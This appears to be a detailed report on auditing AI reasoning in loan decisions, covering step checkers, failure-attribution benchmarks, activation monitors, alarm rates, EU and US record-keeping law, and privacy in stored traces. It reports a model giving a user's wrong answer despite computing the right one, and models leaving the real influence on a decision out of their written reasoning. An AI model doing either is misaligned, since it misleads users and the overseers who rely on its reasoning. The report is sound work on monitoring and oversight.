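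### Auditing without a reference answer

Someone who checks a loan trace has the policy and the application, but not the correct answer. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tests auditors that work under this restriction. The auditor is a language model that scores a trace on whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the trace considers alternatives, and whether the evidence is of the right causal kind. A correlation, for instance, doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. If the combined score is below a target of 0.8, the auditor criticises the trace and the original model revises it.

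In one maths problem, the user wrongly suggested that the answer was 50. The model added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 to agree with the user. An auditor doesn't need the right answer to see that this conclusion contradicts the sum. Across 500 school maths problems, wrong hints like this lowered the accuracy of six models by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. Firmly worded criticism from the auditor recovered 2.6 to 6.4 points.

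The results were weaker for 1,000 questions about cause and effect. The auditor detected 77–91% of the errors, depending on the model under audit, but the models corrected only about half of the detected errors. They also abandoned 21–32% of their correct answers. The net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 9.7 points. These tests used old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may respond better to criticism. Until the bank has tested its own model, it would be safer to send a flagged decision to a person than to let the model rewrite it.

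The choice of auditor also affects the result. Criticism appeared to produce a net gain of 30 right answers when GPT-4o judged a set of responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a net loss of 11 when the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses.

In 51 of the causal cases, no form of criticism led any model to the right answer. The models wrote well-organised arguments that agreed with their conclusions, but both the arguments and the conclusions were wrong. An auditor that looks for gaps between the steps and the conclusion would find none in such a trace. The error in the loan case is easier to catch because the bank can give the auditor the rule about short debts, and counting the car loan plainly breaks that rule.

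### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

An agent run may include dozens of messages and tool calls, often from several agents working together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a test in which a model must find the step that made a run fail. Their paper, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defines the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The test contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15–30% of their first labels.

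Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is much easier because a run has only a few agents. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 60% of the runs from a hand-built system but the right step in only 7%. A developer who relied on it would often look for the mistake in the wrong step, even when it had named the right agent.

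Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46% of Who&When's automatically generated systems and 29% of the hand-built runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports accuracies of 36% and 27% on the two parts of TraceElephant, a later test. On the first part, the five steps it ranked most likely included the right one 78% of the time. Such a list would help an engineer who would otherwise have to read the entire log.

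*ReCast* also reports 84% on the AFTraj-2K test, but a high score can be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared methods with rules that don't read the run. On three sets of customer-service runs, always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time, because most of those agents had given up and by convention the label goes on the step where they gave up. On the automatically generated part of Who&When, always naming the first step was correct 16% of the time, which is better than some published methods. Several published systems clearly beat such rules, but none of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran on agents' logs did so reliably.

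*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found related problems in three other tests, including AFTraj. On each, a predictor that never compares steps matched or beat GPT-4.1. The mix of failures in AFTraj largely determines which method ranks first, so *ReCast*'s 84% is weak evidence that it would find the faulty step in a bank's own logs.

Many failures have no single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and looked for the action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped. The share with such an action depends heavily on the task, at 2% for one shop's customer service and 87% for a set of telecom tasks with a different agent.

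*TRAIL* (2025) asks models to find every error in a run, not just the decisive one. Naagarajan and Streif count an average of four marked errors per run in its data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall and scored 0.67 at spotting misread tool results. GPT-4.1 did well on formatting errors but scored below 0.1, and sometimes zero, on several other types, such as invented tool results. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive error is the most useful one for a developer repairing the system. A full list may be more useful to an investigator who has to explain a decision.

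### Checks that follow fixed rules

An ordinary program can check some reasoning steps. Gull and colleagues built ENGTRACE from 150 templates that generate engineering problems. The program that writes each problem also calculates every intermediate value, so a checker can look for those values in a model's solution. A separate check recomputes each calculation the model writes out.

Gull and colleagues ran eleven models on these problems and collected 24,750 solutions. The arithmetic check flagged up to 23% of a model's correct answers. An expert reviewed 189 of the flags and confirmed that 171 (90%) marked real errors.

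A solution that raises no alarm may still contain errors. In another part of the study, experts labelled every step of 300 solutions. The arithmetic check and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked in solutions with right answers. Gull and colleagues also planted a misstated rule in 60 solutions with right answers. The fixed checks flagged none of them, and four language-model judges each recognised at most about a third.

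An arithmetic check would miss the loan model's mistake, because the model adds and divides correctly and its only error is counting the car loan. To catch it, the bank would have to write a program that leaves out debts with fewer than 10 payments and compares its total with the model's. Such a program is easy to write for two numerical rules but much harder for a rule such as "the applicant's income must be stable", because someone would first have to define "stable" precisely enough for a program.

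*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how a high agreement rate can hide missed errors. It used a fixed set of rules to judge tool calls by agents that extract data from technical datasheets. The rules agreed with a human reviewer on 24 of 27 cases. But the reviewer found problems in only six cases, and the rules caught three of those.

Mathematics allows the strictest kind of check. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Someone has to write the proof in the program's formal language, and the program can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. A decision that depends on reading a customer's letter can't be fully expressed in this language.

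### Errors that the model never uses

A step checker can correctly flag an error that had no effect on the answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to wrong steps in maths and science problems. They used language models to divide 1,260 traces into about 248,000 steps, link each step to the earlier ones it draws on, and judge whether the reasoning was correct.

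In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer. Many belonged to an approach that the model later abandoned. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. If these proportions held for the bank's model, a checker that flagged every wrong step would flag about six harmless steps for each one that led to a wrong answer.

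Models also correct many of their own mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that where a model explicitly replaced an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. Steps that a model commented on favourably were correct 78% of the time, compared with 46% for those it commented on negatively. Software could use these comments as a first signal of errors with little extra computation, although it would miss any error the model hadn't flagged.

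A checker could flag fewer harmless errors by following the links between reasoning steps and ignoring wrong steps that don't lead to the answer. However, the best model for finding these links had an F1 score of only 0.65 against human annotators, so the checker could ignore errors that affect the answer or flag ones that don't.

The text may also be a poor guide to which steps the model used. Lee and colleagues compared their links between steps with a test inside one model, QwQ-32B, that hides an earlier step and measures how much the probabilities of a later step change. The results predicted the links hardly better than assuming that each step depends on the ones nearest to it. The internal test may be noisy over long distances, or the model may rely on steps that a reader would call unused. Until researchers know which, it is risky to assume that an error is harmless because it appears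 unused.

### Reading the activations

A *probe* looks for signs of error in the activations instead of the text. To train one, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, such as true and false claims, and records the activations at one layer for a chosen token. A simple classifier then learns how much weight to give each number. If h is the list of activations, w the list of learned weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate that a claim is false is

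p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A probe doesn't change the model. It multiplies and adds activations the model has already calculated, so it can run on every token as the model writes. But a probe learns whatever distinguishes the true claims in its training set from the false ones. If the false claims are mostly about obscure people, it may learn to detect obscure people rather than false claims.

Naagarajan and Streif use a related method that needs no examples of failure. They collect activations from successful runs and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. They then measure how far each step of a new run is from normal:

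z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here d is the number of activations in the list, which ranged from 3,584 to 8,192 in the tests. A run's score is the z of its most unusual step. Scoring a run takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

The test covered 660 runs in which a small Llama model served airline and shop customers, only 64 of which succeeded. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Scores based on the activations had an AUROC of 0.787. Conversation length gave 0.640, because failed runs tended to be longer, and comparing the text with successful runs gave 0.551. A language model that read the conversations scored 0.433, no better than guessing, and labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Success depended on the final state of the shop's or airline's database, and an agent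 could end the conversation just as politely whether the run had succeeded or failed.

Some of the activations' advantage came from easy cases. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of conversation length, the score fell to 0.679. It was 0.624, only modestly better than chance, on failures in which no tool had reported an error, which are the cases where a bank would most need a warning.

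The pattern that marks a failure seems to be spread across many features. A search for single features that were active in failing runs and inactive in successful ones found almost none, and the few candidates did much worse than the full list of features. A probe trained on labelled failures also did worse than measuring the distance from normal activations. On this evidence, monitoring a single internal "error signal" wouldn't work for agents like these.

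### Which checks carry over to another system

The bank can use a step checker on any model whose reasoning trace it can see. It can apply fixed rules to the answer and the tool calls even if the provider hides the reasoning. It can read activations only if it runs a model with published weights. Otherwise, it has to persuade the provider to do the checking. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, where checks on a model's stated confidence work through any interface but checks on internal signals require the provider's level of access.

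Naagarajan and Streif's method worked on other tasks, but less consistently. On school maths problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, it scored 0.733 for one Qwen model and 0.809 for a larger one. For a Mistral model it scored about 0.63, slightly lower than a method that compares the text. The bank couldn't use someone else's measurements of normal activations, because the numbers mean something different in each model. Naagarajan and Streif recommend that every deployment collect its own successful runs and recheck the results regularly.

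Checks on text can also depend on which language model plays the customer in these tests. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in that role with a local model, the score for comparing text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the score for activations rose slightly. A text monitor tested with one kind of customer might therefore fail with another.

### One alarm in four

In the earlier example, the bank makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 200 of them contain consequential errors. A check that catches 80% of the errors finds 160 and misses 40. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 decisions, it raises 490 false alarms. About one in four of the 650 alarms is then real.

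Few of the alarms are real because errors are rare, even though the check is fairly good. Wang and colleagues' panel flagged 97% of the wrong AIME answers and 33% of the right ones. One attempt in five was wrong, so 42% of its alarms were real. At the bank, only one decision in 50 is wrong, so the same two rates would make about 6% of the alarms real.

Naagarajan and Streif give similar figures for their monitor. When they let it flag 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its alarms are real if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are real if 1% fail. These figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures. The table applies all three pairs of rates to the bank's day. Neither of the published pairs comes from loan decisions, so the last two rows illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict how either check would perform on loans.

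| Check | Errors caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical check (80% caught, 5% false alarms) | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Panel of models, at its AIME rates | 194 | 3,222 | 6% |
| Activation monitor, at its customer-service rates | About 127 | 980 | About 11% |

For half of its alarms to be real while it still catches 160 errors, the hypothetical check could wrongly flag at most 1.6% of the correct decisions. The bank could also run two checks and act only when both raise an alarm. If each had the same rates as the first and they made their mistakes independently, both would flag 128 real errors and about 25 correct decisions. More than four-fifths of the alarms would be real, but the bank would miss 72 errors instead of 40. The real result would probably be worse, because two language models that read the same trace are unlikely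 to make independent mistakes. The same plausible argument could mislead both.

Even with three false alarms for every real one, the check helps reviewers find far more errors for the same amount of reading. They can find up to 160 errors in the 650 flagged traces, compared with an expected 13 in 650 traces chosen at random. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first, not to replace their review. The 9,350 decisions without an alarm would still include 40 wrong ones, or about one in 230.

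## What the law requires to be recorded

The bank can re-examine one of those 40 wrong decisions only if it still has a record of the run. The law where it lends partly determines what it must keep. Most legal record-keeping duties for AI cover data, tests and the finished system. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act may also require a record of the reasoning behind a single decision, but its wording can be read either way.

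### When the European rules start

Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so the bank's loan model qualifies. A bank that builds such a system on another company's model and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer, and has the duties of both.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The EU published it on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the Omnibus clarifies a grace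 period for older systems. If a private company's system is in service before the start date, the high-risk rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that launches its loan model in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years.

### Data and technical documentation

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Their data management has to cover where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what biases it might contain and what is missing from it. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The bank's training data could meet this demanding standard and its model could still count the car loan.

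Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. The contents listed in Annex IV include the system's general logic, its main design choices, a description of the training data, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. It resembles a system card written for regulators, but it also includes test logs. If the provider tested a reasoning model and saved its traces, those logs could contain intermediate computation from the provider's tests, but not from any customer's application.

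Since August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that develop general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, give certain information to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has sections on public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. A large developer lists the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A reader could learn from the summary which websites contributed most to a model, but not what the model did with an application.

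### The logging duty

Article 12 is the only one of these provisions that requires a system to record its own operation. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The aim is a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. activeMind.legal's *Article 12* gives the three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

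- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it has gone into use, as Article 72 requires;
- helping the deployer monitor how it operates, as Article 26 requires.

"Risk" is defined here as risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so an error that only costs the bank money wouldn't count.

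Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If the bank refused an applicant in January 2028 and she complained in August, a log kept only for the minimum period would be gone. Banks may have to keep their logs longer, because the Act treats them as part of the records banks hold under financial services law.

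Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The provider could do this by counting wrong decisions, without reading any traces. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists Commission guidance on this monitoring as still to come.

### Two readings of "events"

The Act doesn't define "event". On the narrow reading, events are things that happen to or around the model, such as a request arriving, a search returning a document, a tool failing or the system issuing a decision. Software engineers normally use the word this way. The only itemised list in Article 12 also supports this reading. It covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems should record when someone used them, which database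 they searched, which data matched and who verified the result. The list doesn't include the long internal computation that a face-matching system also performs.

On the broad reading, events include reasoning steps wherever someone would need them to identify a risk. This reading relies on the purposes of Article 12, which requires traceability of the system's "functioning", not only of its inputs and outputs, and the recording of events relevant to finding risks. Suppose the bank's model refuses two applicants at the same ratio, one because it counted a car loan and the other because of her postcode. The second refusal may involve unlawful discrimination, which is a risk to a fundamental right, but the two runs could look the same in a log of inputs and outputs. Article 73 adds some support. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate and must not alter the system in a way that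 could hamper a later evaluation of the causes. Protecting evidence of causes after an incident would be odd if the system never had to record any.

The narrow reading is defensible for patterns of discrimination, which show up in the inputs and outputs of many decisions taken together. If the model refuses people from one postcode twice as often as similar applicants elsewhere, the bank can find this without any reasoning traces. Inputs and outputs may even be more reliable evidence than traces, since the models in the hint experiments often left the real influence out of their written reasoning. This defence doesn't work for a rare error, which would be lost in the averages.

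The broad reading might also prevent a bank from building a lawful loan system on hosted models from several leading providers, because those providers withhold the models' full reasoning. The duty to *keep* logs covers only logs under a company's control, but Article 12 is a requirement on how the system is built. If it covered reasoning steps, the bank might be unable to meet it. The Act does require suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access that provider needs to comply, so the bank would have some basis for asking for the traces. But it is hard to believe that legislators meant the word "events" to exclude much of the market.

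Neither reading plausibly requires a full record of activations. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token in each layer would produce about 2.6 gigabytes of activations per decision if it wrote 2,000 tokens for each application and each activation took two bytes to store. The bank's 10,000 daily decisions would produce about 26 terabytes. A level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" surely doesn't require storing that much data for a check of debts against income.

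The narrow reading better predicts the minimum that authorities will enforce. The bank still can't treat the itemised list as a safe minimum for its own logs, because the list applies only to biometric systems. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not specify what data to record. For the risk purpose, the guide suggests identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and tracing a model back to its training data, which fits the narrow reading.

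### Standards and official guidance

Official guidance hasn't settled the question. FPF's timeline includes Commission guidelines on Article 8(2), risk management under Article 9(10) and quality management under Article 17(3), but none of these is the logging article. No authority has had to decide a case yet, because the logging duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

Technical standards may settle in practice what must be recorded. If the EU formally adopts a standard for the AI Act, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Two standards on logging are in preparation. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The European one is prEN 18229-1. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026),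 went out for comment in May.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither standard was finished, though the international one had reached its final draft. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 may take longer. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists its publication date as 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the logging duty starts. StandICT.eu notes that the standard is designed for use with a risk management system. Each provider could therefore be left to decide, from its own risk assessment, whether to record a reasoning step as an event.

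### The refused applicant's log

The applicant's payments were 32% of her income, but the model counted her car loan, calculated 41% and refused her. On the narrow reading, the bank's log would contain her application, the policy version, the model version and the refusal. Anyone could show that the decision was wrong by redoing the calculation from the logged figures. An investigator might guess that the model had counted the car loan, because including it puts the ratio over the limit. But the log would also be consistent with the model misreading her income or reacting to her postcode.

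On the broad reading, the bank would also have to keep the trace if it needed it to identify a risk to her rights. The investigator could then find the step that counted the loan, though the trace alone wouldn't prove that this step caused the refusal. Still, a single arithmetic slip isn't obviously a risk to a *fundamental* right, and the bank could argue that it only had to keep traces if such slips were common or mainly affected one group. The difficulty with that argument is that the bank has to decide what to log before it knows which kind of error it will be looking for.

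### The right to an explanation

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* describes Article 86 as giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that uses the system. The right doesn't depend on what the bank has logged. It applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

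If the bank told the applicant that her payments came to 2,050, she could see that the total included her car loan, which she couldn't tell from a letter saying only that her debts were too high for her income. Both explanations arguably describe a main element of the decision. A bank without the trace gets 32% when it redoes the calculation to write the letter, so it discovers that it should have approved her but can't accurately explain why it didn't.

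She may not need Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The bank's written policy would not meet that standard in her case because the model didn't apply it.

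### California's two laws

AB 2013, one of two California AI transparency laws that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law lists twelve items, all about data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data.

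SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. They must publish a report with each new model, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A wrongly refused loan falls far below that threshold, and neither law requires anyone to keep a record of an individual run.

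### American banking guidance

For 15 years, American banks worked from guidance on "model risk", the danger of losses from decisions based on faulty models. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked. In April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has two sentences on documentation, which describe the general benefits but don't list what to record. The new guidance isn't enforceable, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

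The bank's reasoning model is therefore outside the guidance. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the spreadsheet that could do the same job. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. If the bank followed the guidance anyway, one of the main checks would be to compare the model's outputs with what later happened. The bank could do this for approved loans by checking whether customers repaid them, but it couldn't detect a wrongful refusal this way because a refused applicant has no repayment record to compare.

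In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, said it would issue a request for information about generative AI "in the near future". By October, regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to a Reuters story, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI, including its use in credit decisions. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", which a presidential order in October had substituted for "artificial intelligence".

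Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that, under the framework, examiners can rate a system partly on whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for the notice a lender must send after refusing an applicant. The framework puts real-time credit decisions in its highest risk tier. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework also mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions.

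These are suggestions to examiners, not duties for banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the text mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. In National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, lawyers advise banks to preserve inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes, but they do not list reasoning traces.

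The bank must send a refusal notice. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Under the official commentary, these must describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The regulation's sample form includes the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income". If the bank gave that reason, it would correctly name the factor the model used, but the applicant could not tell from it that the model had got the total wrong.

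Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application, and any other recorded information they used in evaluating it, for 25 months after telling the applicant of the decision. If the bank had saved the model's trace and an employee had read it before refusing her, the trace would arguably count as information used in the evaluation. The regulation does not require the bank to save a trace in the first place.

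## What a working monitoring system would need

The law doesn't clearly require the bank to keep reasoning traces, so the bank has to decide for itself. Suppose it keeps them because it wants to find wrong decisions before its applicants do. Storing the traces is the easy part. The bank also has to choose which of its 10,000 daily runs to check and decide in advance what to do when a check finds a problem.

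### The record for one run

A good record lets someone who wasn't there find the first wrong step and work out whether it came from the inputs, the model or the serving software.

| Part of the record | What the bank stores | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Identifier, time, and any earlier runs whose output it used | Whether the error began in an earlier run |
| Model | Exact version, including any quantisation | Which published test results apply |
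| Serving software | Build, server or region, prompt template version | Whether answers got worse after a change |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, token limit, reasoning effort requested, reasoning tokens used | Whether the model reasoned less than usual |
| Input | The exact tokens sent to the model, with the versions of all documents and memory items | Whether the error was already in the input |
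| Tools | The call the model wrote, the call the software ran, and the unformatted result | Whether the model or the tool went wrong |
| Reasoning | The trace, and the status of each part of it | Where the first wrong step is |
| Output | The answer and the action that followed | Whether the system did what the answer implied |
| Checks | The version, score and alarm threshold of each check | Why nothing stopped the run |
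| Review | Who looked, what they saw, what they decided and how long they took | Whether anyone really checked the decision |

The record needs to include the actual value of the reasoning effort setting. If it contains only "default", it will look the same before and after the provider changes the default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

A reasoning field may be empty because the model wrote no reasoning, the provider withheld it, a developer at the bank forgot to switch summaries on, or the software deleted it. Each part of the trace therefore needs a status, such as complete, summarised, encrypted, withheld, cut off, deleted or redacted. Yu and colleagues mark whatever an evaluator couldn't inspect as unknown, and the bank should do the same in its statistics. If it counted unavailable traces as error-free, it could reduce its measured rate of reasoning errors to zero by switching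 the traces off.

Some information, such as a complaint or a reviewer's finding, arrives after the run. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a schema that seals each record with a hash and adds later findings as separate entries linked to it, so nobody has to edit the original.

### What published proposals record

Solozobov's schema is the most detailed of the recent proposals. It has fields for a decision's inputs, the model version, the model's confidence, the output, the other systems involved and any human override. Solozobov compared it with more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all of model inference, policy rules, links between systems and governance information. For a neural network, though, the schema records the inputs and output but not the computation between them, so it would preserve the applicant's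 figures and the decision to refuse her, but not the step that counted her car loan.

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj et al., 2026) describes a platform that collects OpenTelemetry entries while an application runs and packages them for auditors. Its worked example is a loan approval assistant. The software blocks attempts to manipulate the prompt, masks personal details, calls the model, stores hashes of the input and output, and queues the case for a human reviewer. The fields listed for the model call include the model's version, delay and token counts, but no reasoning steps.

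A bank that used Traccia would also have to track when its raw traces are due for deletion. The platform deletes them on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, but keeps human reviews and incident reports in a separate database. The bank could end up with proof that an employee approved a decision but no record of what the employee had looked at.

Nakrani's audit library is the only one whose overhead has been measured. It takes about 22 microseconds to record an event. If each loan run produced six events, a day's logging would take under a second and a half of computing time. Checking a chain of 100,000 events for alterations takes 1.2 seconds. The library can also list, in order, everything upstream of a given conclusion, which is what a reviewer usually wants. The bank would have to choose to include the reasoning trace in the entry for each inference.

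*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's 2026 poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that companies log full reasoning traces for high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request. The poster argues that this needs no research breakthrough and could go into a technical annex to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It acknowledges that a logged trace is useful only if it reflects the model's computation. It also notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, whose traces nobody systematically keeps together.

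*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready 20 such mechanisms are, using four large providers' documentation. Retrieval logging and the monitoring of reasoning traces get the top rating, "currently deployable". That rating only requires that at least one major provider has the basic technology in commercial use, and for reasoning it covers providers that return only summaries. Ansari, using evidence from May 2026, describes Anthropic as offering raw reasoning, but according to Anthropic's current guide it does not. A second rater, who assessed seven of the mechanisms, placed reasoning monitoring one step lower. Ansari found no provider that offers activation monitoring through its API.

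| Proposal | Does the record include the reasoning? | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Caparelli Piochi | Yes, in full, for high-risk uses | None reported |
| Nakrani | Only if the user adds it | Speed; detection of 2,000 alterations |
| Solozobov | No | Comparison with other formats; speed estimated from other systems |
| Naik and colleagues | Not in the loan example | One illustrative case |
| Ansari | Rates existing services | Second rater for 7 of 20 mechanisms |

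These tests show fairly clearly that a bank can write a log quickly and detect changes to it. They don't measure whether an investigator with the log finds more faulty steps than one without it. A related question, which Yu and colleagues list as open, is whether knowing where an error is leads to better repairs than a simple warning that the answer may be wrong.

### Personal data in the traces

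The strongest objection to keeping traces is privacy. A loan model reasons about someone's income and debts, so its trace contains those details, and telling the model to leave them out doesn't help much. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reasoning models on fictional user profiles, with instructions to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details. Between 19% and 78% of the traces, depending on the model, contained real details anyway. No model used placeholders in more than about 5% of its traces.

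When Green and colleagues made three models reason for six times as many tokens, the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points, although the final answers revealed less. A company that checked only its model's answers might think that privacy had improved.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by asking them for 11 kinds of personal data that were in their prompts, such as names and credit card numbers. Responses repeated the data 52.3% of the time after a plain request and 86.3% after a request for step-by-step reasoning. The prompts asked for the data, so these aren't rates for ordinary use, but they suggest that written reasoning readily copies what is in the model's context. The paper's list of possible attackers includes people who later get access to stored traces and logs.

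The bank could filter the traces before storing them. Ahrend and colleagues tried four filters, from a list of fixed patterns to a second language model, and none was best for every model. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found that a sensitive conclusion can appear in a trace even when the final answer leaves it out. If a loan model infers from an applicant's spending that she is ill, a filter may have nothing to match, because that conclusion isn't copied from her application.

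A filter that removed all personal data would also remove the car loan's monthly payment and the number of payments left (8), which an investigator needs to find the mistake. The bank shouldn't make the model reason in placeholders either, because Green and colleagues found that anonymising the reasoning made their agents less useful.

The bank would do better to keep two copies of each applicant's trace. Staff who do routine reviews would see a copy without names, addresses and account numbers. The full copy would stay encrypted, only a short list of people could open it, and the system would log each time they did. The bank should delete both copies when the period for complaints and legal claims ends. Deleting them earlier would protect the applicant's privacy but also destroy some of her best evidence against the bank.

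### Text is small and activations are not

Suppose each run uses 8,000 tokens. At 4 bytes a token, a day's text comes to

10,000 × 8,000 × 4 = 320,000,000 bytes

or 320 MB. Solozobov estimates that the fullest version of the schema takes 5 to 20 kilobytes per decision, which adds at most 200 MB. At this rate, 25 months of complete records would take about 400 GB and fit on a laptop.

Activations are another matter. Even if the bank keeps only one layer, at 8,192 two-byte values per token, a day's activations fill

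10,000 × 8,000 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 trillion bytes

or 1.3 TB, about 4,000 times as much as the text. Over 25 months, one layer would need about 1,000 TB.

A monitoring system should run any probe while the activations are still in memory, then keep only the scores. At 80 million tokens a day, storing a two-byte score for each token would take 160 MB, and storing only the highest score for each reasoning step would take far less. The system should also record the probe's version, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different in another version.

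The bank then can't simply apply next year's better probe to this year's runs. But if it has the model's weights and the exact tokens, it can feed a stored run back through the model and recompute the activations to within rounding error. This takes little computing, so the bank could do it for every disputed case. If a software fault affected the original run, though, rerunning it on working software won't reproduce the fault.

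### Live checks, samples and complaints

The bank should run its simplest checks on every decision before it sends the letter, starting with a small program that applies the two loan rules. The bank presumably still needs the model to read payslips and letters. Other simple checks can look for a missing trace, a tool call without a result, or an answer that contradicts the last line of the reasoning.

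Language models that check each step cost more. Wang and colleagues' panel of three cheap judges cost about 6 cents per competition solution. At that price, the bank would pay $600 a day to check everything, compared with nearly $4,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Loan traces may well be cheaper to check, and the bank can use Opus only for large loans and cases where the cheap checks disagree.

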